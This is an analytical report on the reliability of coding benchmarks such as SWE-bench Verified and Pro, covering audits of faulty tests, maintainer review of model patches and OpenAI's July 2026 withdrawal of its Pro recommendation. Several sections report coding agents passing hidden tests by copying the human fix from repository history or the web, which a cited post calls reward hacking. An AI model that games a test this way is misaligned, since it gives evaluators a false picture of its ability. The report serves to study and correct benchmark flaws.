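The main argument for public tests is that outsiders can check them. Brand and Denain found invalid tasks in Verified because they could read the bug reports, hidden tests and gold patches. Nobody outside OpenAI can do the same for Expert-SWE, the private test that OpenAI featured in its GPT-5.5 launch. Independent groups can also run every model on a public test under the same conditions, as the SWE-bench team did.

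Private tests are also hard to hide from model developers. When a Hacker News commenter suggested hidden benchmarks, another asked how anyone could hide the tasks from a company whose model runs on its own servers. To test the model, an evaluator has to send each task to the developer and trust the developer not to keep it.

Public tasks have their own security problem because the answers are online. CAIS collected examples of agents finding the human fix in a repository's history or on the internet instead of writing their own. It blocked the routes it knew about but warned that more capable models might find others.

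When Press argued in June that near-zero early scores count against memorisation, he was defending ProgramBench as well as SWE-bench.

But low scores can have other causes. GPT-4's first score on SWE-bench Lite was low mostly because of its scaffold, since the same model, with no change in what it had memorized, scored about ten times higher with a later scaffold.

Early scores are also weak evidence about models trained later. By 2026 a new model's training data could include the SWE-bench dataset itself, with the gold patches, as well as solutions published by other agents and years of discussion of individual tasks. Latent Space similarly wrote that the test's popularity spreads examples into other text collections. Claude 2 could not have learned from material that did not exist in 2023. Press's argument is stronger for ProgramBench, which was about a month old when he made it, because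 its low scores come from current models. The argument will weaken as developers train new models on what people write about ProgramBench.

A more useful check compares a model's scores on similar sets of tasks at the same time. *The SWE-Bench Illusion* argues that real skill should carry over between comparable sets of tasks, while memorisation should produce unusually high scores where tasks overlap with the training data. This check can detect memorisation in a current model, whatever its predecessors scored. However, a model may also score lower on unfamiliar tasks because they are harder.

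Public tests can still reveal large differences between models, and an evaluator can look for contamination and report it. But low scores in 2023 don't show that high scores in 2026 are reliable.

### Would maintainers accept the patches?

Both sides of this dispute mostly assumed that sound tests can separate good code from bad. METR examined that assumption by consulting project maintainers, who decide what code to accept.

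METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the twelve projects in Verified. Two were from scikit-learn, one was from the documentation tool Sphinx and one was from the testing tool pytest. These projects account for 95 of the 500 tasks. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches from Epoch AI's test runs, of which 265 had passed the hidden tests and 31 had failed. Five models wrote the patches, ranging from an early version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

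The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, where they normally work, and METR did not tell them whether a human or a model had written each one. They accepted each patch or requested changes, and gave their main reason. METR made some allowances for the models by removing leftover debugging files and telling the maintainers not to object if a patch lacked new tests.

Reviewers can be inconsistent, so METR also gave the maintainers 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had merged years earlier. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. They rated the average human patch as about 90% of the way to acceptable, which suggests that many rejections were over small matters on which reviewers differ.

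METR used the 68% acceptance rate for human patches as a baseline. On average, the five models passed the hidden tests on about 56% of the 95 tasks, and METR's figures imply that maintainers would have accepted their work on about 21%. Dividing 21% by 0.68 gives about 31%, an estimate of the models' acceptance rate if reviewers had accepted every human patch. METR itself calculated that the adjusted rate is 24.2 points below the test score, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without the adjustment the gap is 34.9 points, and both gaps are far too large to be due to chance.

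METR notes that maintainers may have recognised some of the human patches. If that made them more willing to accept those patches, the baseline is too high and the adjusted figure understates the models' performance. The maintainers also had no access to the automated checks that projects normally run on new code. Instead, METR told them that the patches had passed a set of tests.

Better tests could catch only some of the faults that led to rejection. Some rejected patches did not solve the reported problem or broke other code, which more thorough tests might have caught. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, and a test that runs the code and checks the result can't detect that. METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker on code quality than Anthropic's models, and most of the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality.

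METR also looked for the opposite error, in which the tests reject a good patch. The 31 failed patches covered 27 tasks, and maintainers accepted a failed patch on only one of them. This gives some reason to think that most failures in METR's sample were real, but it is compatible with OpenAI's finding that 82 tasks were seriously flawed, most of them because their tests reject correct solutions. METR's sample was small, so the true rate could be as high as about 19%, and it included nothing from Django or SymPy. An unfair test also changes the result only when the model's patch is otherwise good, and the maintainers were judging quality as well as whether the code worked.

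METR is much less sure whether the gap is growing. Maintainers' acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. The difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR included only models that were the best available at release. In scikit-learn, acceptance rose faster than test scores.

METR claims that a score of 60% doesn't mean a model can resolve 60% of real issues to a maintainer's satisfaction. It adds that this makes slightly less surprising its earlier finding that AI tools slowed down experienced open-source developers in early 2025, when the best models could solve 40% to 52% of Verified. The study does not show that models are incapable of writing acceptable code. Each had a single attempt with no feedback, in one scaffold, and METR expects that better instructions would fix many of the problems. The newest model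 was Sonnet 4.5, so later ones may do better.

### What this means for a replacement

METR did not study Pro, but Pro also relies on tests that a project's developers wrote. Those tests don't check whether the code is readable or fits the project, however detailed the task description is. The problem could be larger on Pro, because its gold patches change 107 lines on average, against about 17 for the human patches in METR's sample, and a longer patch gives a reviewer more to object to. OpenAI's recommendation therefore addressed the age and difficulty of Verified's tasks but not this weakness. Glaese acknowledged the gap on the podcast, saying that users also care whether code is clean, easy to maintain and written the way their team likes.

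Some newer tests try to grade more of what a reviewer would notice. For *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026), engineers wrote 100 change requests, each with its own grader. The grader gives partial credit but also includes conditions that a patch must meet, based on what a maintainer would refuse to merge. For nearly half of the tasks, the grader also has to classify a set of trial patches correctly, including valid alternatives to the reference solution and lazy or deliberately deceptive patches. This checks whether the grader rejects good patches or accepts bad ones. The graders still rely on someone foreseeing a maintainer's objections, and most of their criteria are still programs.

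Results for recent models suggest that agents can pass many tests without finishing the job. *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%* (Faisal, 2026) describes SWE-CoWork, which places agents in a simulated software company where requirements are scattered among 26 colleagues and sometimes conflict. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra passed about 63% of the fail-to-pass tests but fully completed fewer than 8% of their assignments. The gap is partly arithmetic, because passing every check is harder than passing any one of them. If an assignment had six independent checks and an agent had a 63% chance of passing each, it would pass all six only about 6% of the time.

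Tessl's *Public Benchmarks* recommends that software teams use public scores to decide which agents to try, then test those agents on their own code. It points out that a high SWE-bench score is weak evidence of how well an agent will handle a particular team's programming languages, conventions or scale. Tessl sells tools for evaluating agents, so it benefits from this advice, but METR's results support the advice because much of what maintainers objected to was specific to their projects.

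Databricks (2026), a data software company, already does this. On 8 July, the day OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of Pro, Databricks published results from an internal test of coding agents on its own codebase of several million lines. The test measures cost as well as performance. Few teams have the resources to run such a test. One Hacker News commenter said they had no time to build private tests and relied mostly on other people's private and semi-private benchmarks to decide which model to pay for.

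## What did outside audits find wrong with SWE-bench Pro?

Outside auditors found that SWE-bench Pro's hidden tests often reject correct solutions and sometimes accept incomplete ones. At least one test requires a wrong answer. Some of the environments that models worked in contained the solution. The first audit appeared on LessWrong on 24 February 2026, the day after OpenAI recommended the benchmark. In May the start-up Datacurve concluded that the tests had misgraded about a third of the attempts it checked. Scale AI later accepted much of the criticism, and by October it had repaired or removed 480 of the 731 public tasks.

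### The LessWrong audit

The LessWrong post reviewed 100 randomly chosen Pro tasks with Claude's help. It agreed with OpenAI that many SWE-bench Verified tasks were broken, but argued that Pro was much worse and urged developers not to switch. It made three main complaints about Pro.

One problem was low-coverage tests, which check so little that incomplete solutions pass. A task from the forum software NodeBB is to let users register with an invitation token and no email address. Both relevant tests supply an email address, so a solution that still required one could pass.

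The author guessed that Scale AI had accepted any commit that changed a test file, even trivially. Scale AI also required at least one fail-to-pass test, but a test can meet that requirement without checking the requested behavior. In the NodeBB case, the developers had only updated existing tests to call a function in a new way. Such tests count as fail-to-pass even though they don't check registration without an email.

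The second complaint was that some tests require a wrong answer. One task involves Flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off. Flipt has one operator that checks whether a value is in a list and another that checks whether it is absent. Flipt's developers had mistakenly made both behave the same way, and their tests contained the same mistake. One test checks whether 3 is absent from a list containing 5, 3.14159 and 4, and passes only if the answer is "false". The developers later fixed the bug, but the benchmark kept the old test, so a model that follows the task description fails.

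The third complaint was about the requirements lists that Scale AI had added to make the grading fair. Deng and colleagues had said that these lists would describe expected behaviour without explaining how to implement it. The LessWrong author found that they often went far beyond what the tests needed. In a task from Tutanota, an encrypted email service, the tests covered the core feature but not the extra implementation details on the list. Such details can give the model part of the design. A model can also ignore the untested details and still pass, while a more careful model gets no credit for implementing them.

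Scale AI's own review later confirmed some of this. Dan and colleagues count 22 tasks whose descriptions gave away details of the solution or the tests. One Tutanota description named the function and the error-handling block the model should change. The repaired version describes only how errors should appear to the rest of the program. But Scale AI's engineers rejected 26 other reports of this fault from the company's automated audits, and no other type of report proved wrong as often.

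### How far can a model-assisted audit be trusted?

The LessWrong post is better evidence that these faults exist than of how common they are. It called both low-coverage tests and inflated requirements the most common problem. Readers can check the examples without trusting Claude, for example by seeing that 3 is missing from the Flipt list. But counting the faulty tasks would require relying on Claude's judgement or having a person review each one.

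The same author's earlier post, *Every Benchmark is Broken*, shows how such counts can go wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 reviewed Terminal-Bench 2.0 and gave 15 tasks low ratings for test coverage. The author checked these by hand and found that two were false alarms and three more needed expertise the author didn't have. In one false alarm, Claude flagged a test for requiring only 90% accuracy, although the task's instructions set that threshold. Similarly, Scale AI's last round of automated audits flagged 200 Pro tasks, and its engineers rejected the complaints about 45 of them.

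A model can also miss faults if it is given only the task, without any attempts at solving it. Scale AI first had an AI agent compare each task's description with the tests and the gold patch. It then examined failed attempts by strong models and flagged 39 more tasks. Dan and colleagues explain that some faults stay hidden until a strong model submits sensible code and still fails.

One of these tasks came from Vuls, a program that scans computers for security flaws. The description required the model to use an application's folder name if its proper name was unreadable. Two agents followed this instruction and reported "Sample.app", but the test expected "Sample". After Scale AI added a note about removing the ".app" ending, all five systems it tested solved the repaired task.

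A commenter on the LessWrong post said they had audited all the tasks and estimated that 15% to 24% were unsolvable. The commenter had reported the problem to Scale AI but received no reply.

### Datacurve's audit

Datacurve audited SWE-bench Pro by checking models' attempts at its tasks. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, Datacurve drew 30 tasks at random and had ten model configurations attempt each task three times, for a total of 900 attempts. A language model then judged whether each patch solved the task, and Datacurve compared the model's verdicts with the results of the hidden tests.

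The tests rejected correct work 24% of the time and accepted incorrect work 8.5% of the time. VentureBeat gives the total as 32%, about the sum of the two, which suggests that both figures are shares of all attempts. If they were instead the share of correct patches rejected and the share of incorrect patches accepted, the overall error rate would be between 8.5% and 24%.

In one case, the project's developers had moved some logic into a private helper function. A model solved the task but wrote the same logic directly into the main code. Its solution failed because the tests imported the helper, just as the pylint test on Verified imported `get_annotation`. Scale AI's interface notes were supposed to prevent such failures.

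The estimate is less precise than 900 attempts would suggest, because the attempts cover only 30 tasks. If each attempt were independent, the margin of error would be about 3 percentage points. If a faulty task misgraded every attempt and a sound one misgraded none, the effective sample size would be 30, and the margin would be about 17 points. The true margin is between the two.

Datacurve's figure of 24% also depends on how lenient its judge was. Faros AI's *OpenAI says 30% of SWE-Bench Pro is broken. We saw it first* describes a similar exercise on about 100 Pro tasks. Faros AI, which sells tools for evaluating coding agents, found 152 patches that failed the hidden tests but that its own AI judge scored higher than the average passing patch. It then had a model classify each patch, using the official fix as a check on the scoring. The model classified 23% as valid solutions with a different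 design and 47% as near misses, which had the right idea but failed because of something like a broken import. Roughly a fifth were mistakes by Faros AI's judge. If Datacurve's judge also gave near misses full credit, the 24% figure is too high.

Datacurve had a commercial interest in the result because it published the audit alongside DeepSWE, its own coding benchmark. VentureBeat noted this interest and called for independent reproduction, which Datacurve had made easier by publishing its tasks and the models' attempts. Datacurve's judge found that DeepSWE's tests accepted incorrect work only 0.3% of the time and rejected correct work 1.1% of the time. An outside audit, *TestJack* (2026), later classed 29 of DeepSWE's 113 task descriptions as underspecified. That does not refute Datacurve's low error rates. In the two cases that *TestJack* examines in detail, DeepSWE's tests passed every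 audited attempt, and the ambiguity concerned behaviour the tests did not check.

### Are the tests mostly too strict or too lenient?

Later research supports Datacurve's finding that many Pro tests are too strict. In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) gave two AI judges each task's description and hidden tests, and flagged a task only if both judges thought the tests would fail some reasonable, correct solution. They flagged 35% of Pro's public tasks and 23% of Verified's. By this measure, overly strict tests affected a larger share of Pro's tasks than Verified's, even though Scale AI had added requirements and interface notes to Pro.

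Aggarwal and Hu first tested the judges on tasks already known to be faulty or sound. The judges caught 35 of 45 Pro tasks that another project had repaired for excessive strictness, so they may miss some faults. They wrongly flagged only 4% of sound tasks, but all the sound tasks came from Verified, and almost every leading agent had solved them. The judges could make more mistakes on Pro's harder tasks. The true share of faulty tasks in Pro could therefore be higher or lower than 35%.

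The LessWrong audit stressed lenient tests, while Datacurve found almost three times as many errors from strict tests as from lenient ones. Both could be right, because the LessWrong author looked at what the tests could let through and Datacurve looked at what models submitted. The lenient NodeBB test misgrades a patch only if the model fails to make the email address optional. A strict test can reject correct patches, which strong models often submit.

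Auditors also disagree about how common low-coverage tests are. In OpenAI's July audit, human reviewers flagged low coverage as the main fault in 9.4% of the tasks, while its AI agents did so in 4.1%.

Dan and colleagues sort all 480 repaired or removed tasks by their main fault:

| Fault | Usual effect on scores | Tasks repaired or removed |
|---|---|---|
| Test checks something the description leaves out | Lowers them | 141 |
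| Description contradicts the test | Lowers them | 15 |
| Grading software or environment is faulty | Lowers them | 247 |
| Test checks too little | Raises them | 34 |
| Description gives away details | Raises them | 22 |
| Other | Unclear | 21 |

The total of 480 overstates how many tasks were unfair. Most of the repairs to the grading software changed only which tests it ran or how it read the results, and many may never have affected a score. Excluding those repairs and the "other" group leaves 212 tasks, or 29% of the public set. Of these, 156 had faults that lower scores and 56 had faults that raise them. The ratio is nearly three to one, as in Datacurve's audit, although Scale AI counted tasks and Datacurve counted attempts.

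If a description omitted something, Scale AI's engineers added it rather than edit the test to match, and a second engineer then had to solve the task from the revised description alone. If the test was at fault, they usually removed the task. Of the 34 low-coverage tasks, they repaired one and discarded 33.

### Solutions left in the test environment

Some Pro environments still contained the human fix in the project's later history, and models with internet access could also find it online. A copied fix passes the hidden tests, so the score alone doesn't reveal the copying.

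Datacurve found that Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 had taken the fix from the project's history in more than 12% of their reviewed attempts. These cases made up about 25% of Opus 4.6's passes and 18% of Opus 4.7's. The rate was around 1% for Google's models and zero for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5.

Copying was much more common in a test by Cursor, which makes an AI code editor. Jain reports in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the fix in 63% of its successful attempts, more often from the web than from the project's history. When Cursor removed the history and restricted internet access, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The score of Cursor's model, Composer 2.5, fell further, from 74.7% to 54.0%, while Opus 4.6 lost less than a point.

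Opus 4.8 had retrieved the fix on roughly 400 tasks, or 63% of its passes, but its score fell by the equivalent of only about 103 tasks, so it could evidently solve most of those 400 without copying. Scale AI saw the same pattern with a leading model that copied the reference solution on 351 tasks that it passed. With access to the source blocked, the model still passed 237 of them.

Cheating did not increase steadily with each new model. The Scale AI study *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) found confirmed cheating on 73% of the tasks compared for Claude Fable 5 and 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but on 11% for Fable 5.1 and none for GPT-6 Astra. The comparisons cover only 36 to 104 tasks per model, and the models did not all run under the same conditions.

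Dan and colleagues cite public reports of the leak in Pro from 2025 and 2026. Jain notes that the team behind the original SWE-bench had the same problem and removed the later history from its own environments. CAIS published a corrected version of Pro for other evaluators, but warned that the official copies in Harbor, the software it used to run the test, might still be unpatched. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis dropped Pro from its rankings after finding that some models had copied solutions. In its revised version, Scale AI removed the later history and blocked all internet access except the connection to the model.

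### Why the errors don't cancel

Strict tests lower scores and lenient tests raise them. In a benchmark with both, these errors can roughly cancel out for one model and still leave other models' scores wrong.

Suppose the tests reject 20% of correct work and accept 30% of incorrect work. A model that correctly solves 60 out of 100 tasks loses 12 passes and gains 12 false ones, so it still scores 60% because the errors happen to cancel out. A better model that solves 80 loses 16 and gains 6, so it scores 70%, which is 10 points above the first model instead of 20.

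In general, if a model really solves a share c of the tasks, and the tests reject a share r of correct work and accept a share a of incorrect work, its score is

c(1 − r) + (1 − c)a

The measured gap between two models is the real gap multiplied by 1 − r − a, which is 0.5 in this example. Both kinds of error narrow the gap, because the tests wrongly reject more of the better model's work and wrongly accept more of the weaker model's.

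If r and a were the same for every model, the ranking would stay the same, apart from chance. But they can differ, because a model that happens to write code the way the original developers did, or remembers their code, will lose less to strict tests, and one that often leaves work unfinished will gain more from lenient tests.

Aggarwal and Hu provide some evidence of such differences on Verified. They had a model loosen the tests on the flagged tasks, then regraded patches from the top 30 entries on the leaderboard. The entries gained between 33 and 60 tasks each, so the correction raised some scores by up to 5.4 points more than others. The loosened tests were probably too lenient overall, since loosening the tests on tasks that neither judge had flagged also let 29% of the failed patches pass. Aggarwal and Hu also cite a study in which stricter tests rejected about 20% of the accepted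 patches and changed the rank of all 30 entries.

Repairing a benchmark does not always change its ranking much. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re fixed 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Scores rose by up to 12 points, but the order of the 19 agents hardly changed (the rank correlation was 0.958, where 1 means an identical order). This is reassuring for comparisons between strong and weak agents, but less so for model launches, which usually compare close competitors, because a few neighbours can swap places without much effect on the correlation.

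Copied solutions are more likely to distort comparisons between companies, since some models copied often and others never did. Anthropic reported a Pro score of 64.3% for Opus 4.7, 6.6 points ahead of GPT-5.4. If 18% of its passes in Anthropic's own runs had also been copied, they would account for 11.6 points, more than the lead. But Opus 4.7 could probably have solved most of those tasks without copying. If it lost a quarter to a third of the copied passes, as the models in Cursor's and Scale AI's tests did, its score would fall by 3 or 4 points and it would still be ahead. The effect would be smaller, or zero, if Anthropic had already removed the solutions from its test environments.

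## Why did OpenAI withdraw its recommendation in July 2026?

OpenAI audited the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro and estimated that about 30% of them were broken, a larger share than it had found in SWE-bench Verified. Outside auditors had been reporting the same kinds of faults since February. OpenAI was behind on Pro, and some readers suspected it of dropping the test for that reason, but Scale AI's own review later found a similar number of faulty tasks.

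### How the audit worked

An automatic filter first checked each task's instructions, tests, and models' attempted solutions, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then had those tasks reviewed in two separate ways.

In one review, AI agents built on Codex investigated each task. They could run the tests, read the project's code and see how models' attempts had failed. Access to the code matters because a vague task description can still be fair. For example, if similar functions in a file all follow the same naming pattern, a programmer can work out what to call the next one. The agents examined each task several times, and a researcher read their summaries and made the final decision. This review marked 200 tasks, or 27.4% of the public set, as broken.

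In the other review, five software engineers examined each task after training on the types of fault and on borderline cases. They judged each task from its description, tests and gold patch before using the filter's analysis. They rated each fault's severity and sent disagreements for further review. They marked 249 tasks (34.1%) as broken.

OpenAI adds that "not broken" was not the engineers' most common label for any of the 286 tasks. So the engineers apparently found fault with 37 tasks that aren't counted in the 249. They may have rated the severity of those faults as too low to matter.

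The two reviews agreed less closely than press coverage suggested. The Decoder wrote that both sides agreed in 74% of cases, but OpenAI's figure describes how often the engineers' labels overlapped with the type of fault the agents had identified. OpenAI doesn't say how many tasks both reviews marked as broken, but the totals imply between 163 and 200. That is 22% to 27% of the test, compared with 34% to 39% for tasks marked by at least one review.

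### Four types of fault

OpenAI sorted the faults into four types: overly strict tests, unstated requirements, low-coverage tests and misleading descriptions. A misleading description contradicts the tests or points the model towards the wrong behaviour. The first two types had also been the main faults in the February audit, which did not have separate categories for the other two.

A small mistake can make a task description misleading. In one Open Library task, according to The Decoder, the description specifies a single space where the hidden test requires two. Morph describes a similar case from the music server Navidrome, which a user reported to Scale AI in August. Under the written requirement, a function must return an empty value for the audio conversion settings, but the test checks for settings with the ID "1". A model that follows the requirement therefore fails. The gold patch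 passes because it does not follow the requirement, so checking it against the test could not have exposed the mistake.

### The tasks that nobody reviewed

Neither the agents nor the engineers reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter did not flag. OpenAI counted all of these as sound, so the true percentage of broken tasks would be higher than reported if the filter missed any. If 5% of the 445 were broken, the engineers' total would rise from 249 to 271, or 37% of the test.

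The filter probably missed low-coverage tests more often than overly strict ones. Strict tests fail sensible solutions, and those failures are more likely to look suspicious than the passes a low-coverage test produces.

The engineers may also have counted too many tasks as broken. They saw only tasks that the filter had flagged, and people who know a task has been flagged may find more to object to. Mixing in some unflagged tasks would have tested for both problems. If the engineers had looked at 100 randomly chosen unflagged tasks and found nothing wrong, OpenAI could have been fairly confident that no more than about 3% of the 445 unflagged tasks were broken.

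### Was there a ceiling at 70%?

If 30% of the tasks are broken and no model can fairly pass a broken task, the highest fair score is 70%, or about 512 tasks. In its post, OpenAI doesn't state this limit but reports that the best models had already reached 80.3%, or 587 tasks. It doesn't name the model behind that score, which was probably Claude Fable 5.

Part of the answer is that "broken" doesn't mean "impossible to pass". A low-coverage test makes a task easier. The engineers most often chose low coverage as the fault in 9.4% of the public set, or about 69 tasks. Taking those away from the 249 leaves 180 tasks with faults that could make a correct solution fail:

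(731 − 180) / 731 = 551 / 731 ≈ 75.4%

The agents' figures give almost the same result, since the agents found low coverage in about 30 tasks, which leaves 170 others and a ceiling of 76.7%. The two reviews therefore disagreed mostly about low-coverage tests, and their counts for the rest were within about ten tasks of each other. This calculation slightly overstates the ceiling, because the engineers often gave a task several labels, and a test that checks too little in one respect can be too strict in another.

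A score of 80.3% is still 36 tasks above the higher fair score implied by the engineers' figures. The model failed 144 tasks, so even if all of those were among the 180, it passed the other 36. It could have done so in several ways.

The model may have guessed correctly. By OpenAI's definition, an overly strict test rejects many correct solutions, but not necessarily all. *What the Specification Did Not Say* (Ding, 2026) measured the effect of such tests on another coding benchmark, SWE-Milestone, where some tests depend on a name or file path that the description doesn't give and a solver can't infer. Groups of tests with such a dependency failed in 80.6% of runs, against 48.4% for comparable groups without one, so agents still passed them about 19% of the time. At that rate, a model would pass about 35 of Pro's 180 unfair tasks. The close match with 36 is a coincidence, since the benchmarks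 and models differ and 36 is only a minimum, but the estimate shows that lucky or well-informed guesses could account for a gap of this size.

The model may also have remembered the missing detail. OpenAI had given the same explanation for how exposure affected Verified scores. Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that in April OpenAI put an asterisk beside GPT-5.5's Pro score, with a note that "labs have noted evidence of memorization".

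A model can also pass a strict test by copying the human fix, which contains whatever detail the test demands. In March, a user of mini-swe-agent found that Claude Opus 4.6 had taken the fix from the project's history in 21 of 100 Pro tasks, according to Morph. The older SWE-agent scaffold hides the history folder when a model lists the files, but mini-swe-agent did not. The maintainers closed the user's report within a week. In September, someone who had submitted a score of 570 out of 731 asked Scale AI not to publish it, saying that 371 of the results contained traces of later versions of the projects or of public tests.

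Finally, the reviewers may have been too harsh. This explanation has become more plausible as scores have risen. Morph lists a developer-reported score of 89.9% for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September. On the original 731 tasks, that would mean 74 failures, so the model would have passed at least 106 of the 180 tasks. It is unlikely to have guessed right that often, so recall, copying and mistakes in the audit probably explain many of those passes.

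Morph mentions a widely shared claim that broken tests caused 68.5% of GPT-5.5's failures on Pro, or about 208 of roughly 303. Neither OpenAI nor Scale AI has confirmed it. Even if GPT-5.5 failed all 180 of the tasks in question, they would make up only 59% of its failures. The claim is therefore probably too high, though unfair tests could still have caused half of the failures.

### Comparison with the February audit

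| | Verified, February | Pro, July |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks reviewed | 138 of 500 | 286 of 731 |
| How OpenAI chose them | o3 did not solve them consistently | An automatic filter found signs of a fault |
| Engineers per task | At least six | Five |
| Work done by AI | Attempting the tasks | Attempting, filtering and investigating the tasks |
| Broken, as a share of tasks reviewed | 59.4% | 69.9% (agents), 87.1% (engineers) |
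| Broken, as a share of the whole test | 16.4% | 27.4% (agents), 34.1% (engineers) |

The audits found that 30% of all tasks in Pro were broken, about twice the share in Verified (16.4%). The better-known figure for Verified, 59.4%, makes it look like the worse test, but it is a share of only the tasks OpenAI reviewed. Some of the difference between the benchmarks comes from counting low-coverage tests, which the February audit had little chance of finding. Without them, the engineers' figure for Pro falls to 24.6%, still well above Verified's 16.4%.

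The July selection method was better at finding faults. In February, OpenAI started from tasks that one model kept failing. Many were just hard, and the engineers found no fault in about 40% of the tasks. The July filter looked for signs of a fault, and the engineers confirmed its selections far more often. OpenAI concluded from this that agents are becoming useful for checking benchmarks on a large scale. That seems right for finding tasks that may be faulty, but the evidence is weaker for replacing the engineers, who reported about twice as many low-coverage tests as the agents did.

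### Why did OpenAI miss the faults in February?

OpenAI's contamination probe of Pro never graded a solution, so it could not have revealed an unfair test.

OpenAI also took Pro's low scores as a sign that models had room to improve. In February the best model failed about 316 of the public tasks. If 180 of the tasks had unfair tests and the model failed most of those, more than half of its failures did not show room for improvement.

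OpenAI says that faults are easier to find now than they were a short time ago, because better models can inspect descriptions, tests and patches in more depth. That is true, but it doesn't excuse much. OpenAI had just paid engineers to review 138 Verified tasks. The LessWrong post that reported similar faults in Pro appeared a day after the recommendation, and the faults were found with help from a model available at the time. A small check would have been enough. If 30% of the tasks are broken, the chance that 20 chosen at random are all sound is 0.7²⁰, or less than one in a thousand.

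OpenAI had reasons to expect better of Pro, since Scale AI's requirements lists and interface notes were meant to prevent these faults. But the tests still came from the projects' own developers. OpenAI explained in July that this causes trouble because developers write such tests to check one particular change, often after a long discussion with colleagues, and not to define what any valid solution must do. The same was true of Verified, so OpenAI knew about the risk when it recommended Pro.

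OpenAI proposes that experienced developers write new benchmarks specifically for testing models. Ding's results on four other benchmarks give this some support. Where task descriptions came from release notes or a language model's summary, a third or more of the tasks depended on details the descriptions left out. Almost none did where people had screened the tasks or written them to fit their tests. But the result depends on how well people do this work, since Scale AI's reviewers had also screened SWE-bench Pro's tests and OpenAI still withdrew its recommendation.

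### SWE-bench Pro V2

Scale AI responded to the criticism of Pro mainly by releasing a corrected benchmark, SWE-bench Pro V2, on 22 September, eleven weeks after the retraction. Users had been reporting faults for months, so the retraction was not the only reason for the new version.

V2 keeps the 11 public projects but has 642 tasks, 89 fewer than before. Scale AI repaired or removed 480 tasks, so it must have repaired 391 and left 251 unchanged.

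Scale AI has cut off internet access and now grades each patch in a fresh copy of the environment, so nothing the model changed in its own workspace can affect the result. Morph adds that each task now comes with its own grader and reference solution, and that V2 includes a subset of hard tasks called HARD-51.

According to Scale AI, the reference solutions pass all 642 tasks. This shows that every task can be passed, but it is weak evidence that the tests are fair, since the reference solution also passed in the Navidrome task. For tasks with incomplete descriptions, the second engineer's attempt was a better check.

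Low-coverage tests are the fault most likely to remain in V2. Scale AI identified 34 of them, close to the roughly 30 that OpenAI's agents found but only half as many as OpenAI's engineers found. If the engineers were right, V2 could still contain dozens of tasks that an incomplete solution can pass.

V2 had little immediate effect on the scores people see. On 22 October, a month after the release, Scale AI's public leaderboard still described the 731-task version and ranked 25 models, with Muse Spark 1.1 first at 61.5%. The page mentioned neither V2 nor OpenAI's retraction. But anyone who downloads the benchmark without choosing a version now gets V2, so a Pro score published since September could refer to either set of tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 came out on the same day as V2, and its score of 89.9% would mean 74 failed tasks on the old set or 65 on the new one.

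### Was OpenAI throwing out a test it was losing?

OpenAI published the retraction on 8 July and released GPT-5.6 Sol the next day. Trade press covered the two together. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* reported that OpenAI wanted developers to stop using Pro, but OpenAI had only advised them to "carefully examine results" on it. In February, it had asked other developers to stop reporting Verified altogether.

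*双标?! 刚被 Grok4.5 反超，OpenAI 立刻推翻自己曾经主推的 AI 编码基准* (2026), reposted on the Chinese news portal Sina, less charitably asked whether OpenAI was applying a double standard by rejecting the test just after being overtaken by Grok 4.5, from Elon Musk's AI company. The headline quotes an internet user's view that OpenAI changes the exam paper when it can't bear to lose.

The part about Grok is not very convincing. Morph lists developer-reported scores of 64.7% for Grok 4.5 and 64.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, a difference of one task. Grok was well ahead of the older GPT-5.5, which scored 58.6%, but OpenAI was about to replace that model. Anthropic's lead was much larger. It had held first place since April, and by July Claude Fable 5 was about 15 points ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol.

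OpenAI stood to gain if people stopped using Pro. In mid-June, Artificial Analysis had replaced Pro with DeepSWE in its index of coding agents. GPT-5.5 in Codex had scored only 31 on Pro in that index, compared with 64 to 84 on other tests. The Decoder reports that the agent's overall score rose from 65 to 76 after the switch, putting it ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, at 73, and within a point of Fable 5. But Artificial Analysis made the switch three weeks before OpenAI's retraction, and did so because of copied solutions rather than broken tasks.

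A motive doesn't make OpenAI's findings wrong, and other people have checked them. The most useful comparison is with Scale AI, which didn't want its benchmark discredited, although by September it also had a new version to promote. The table below leaves out types of fault that OpenAI did not count, such as problems with the grading software.

| Main fault | OpenAI's engineers | OpenAI's agents and researcher | Scale AI |
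|---|---|---|---|
| Low-coverage test | 69 | 30 | 34 |
| Strict test, unstated requirement or misleading description | 180 | 170 | 156 |
| Total | 249 | 200 | 190 |
| Share of the 731 tasks | 34.1% | 27.4% | 26.0% |

Scale AI's total is only slightly below the total from OpenAI's agents. The tasks picked in the three reviews may differ, but clearly the problem is real and OpenAI did not exaggerate it much.

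OpenAI did not publish its verdict on each task, so nobody outside the company can compare the reviews task by task. Ganhotra criticizes both of OpenAI's audits for this omission in an article accepted by *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine. Ganhotra argues that every published leaderboard should have an audit trail, including a second score on the cleanest tasks. With OpenAI's labels, any developer could recalculate its Pro score without the broken tasks, and readers could see whether Anthropic's lead shrank. Removing unfair tests may not change the ranking much. Ding found that the ranking on SWE-Milestone held up, although scores within individual projects shifted and agents that reproduced the original developers' names had an advantage.

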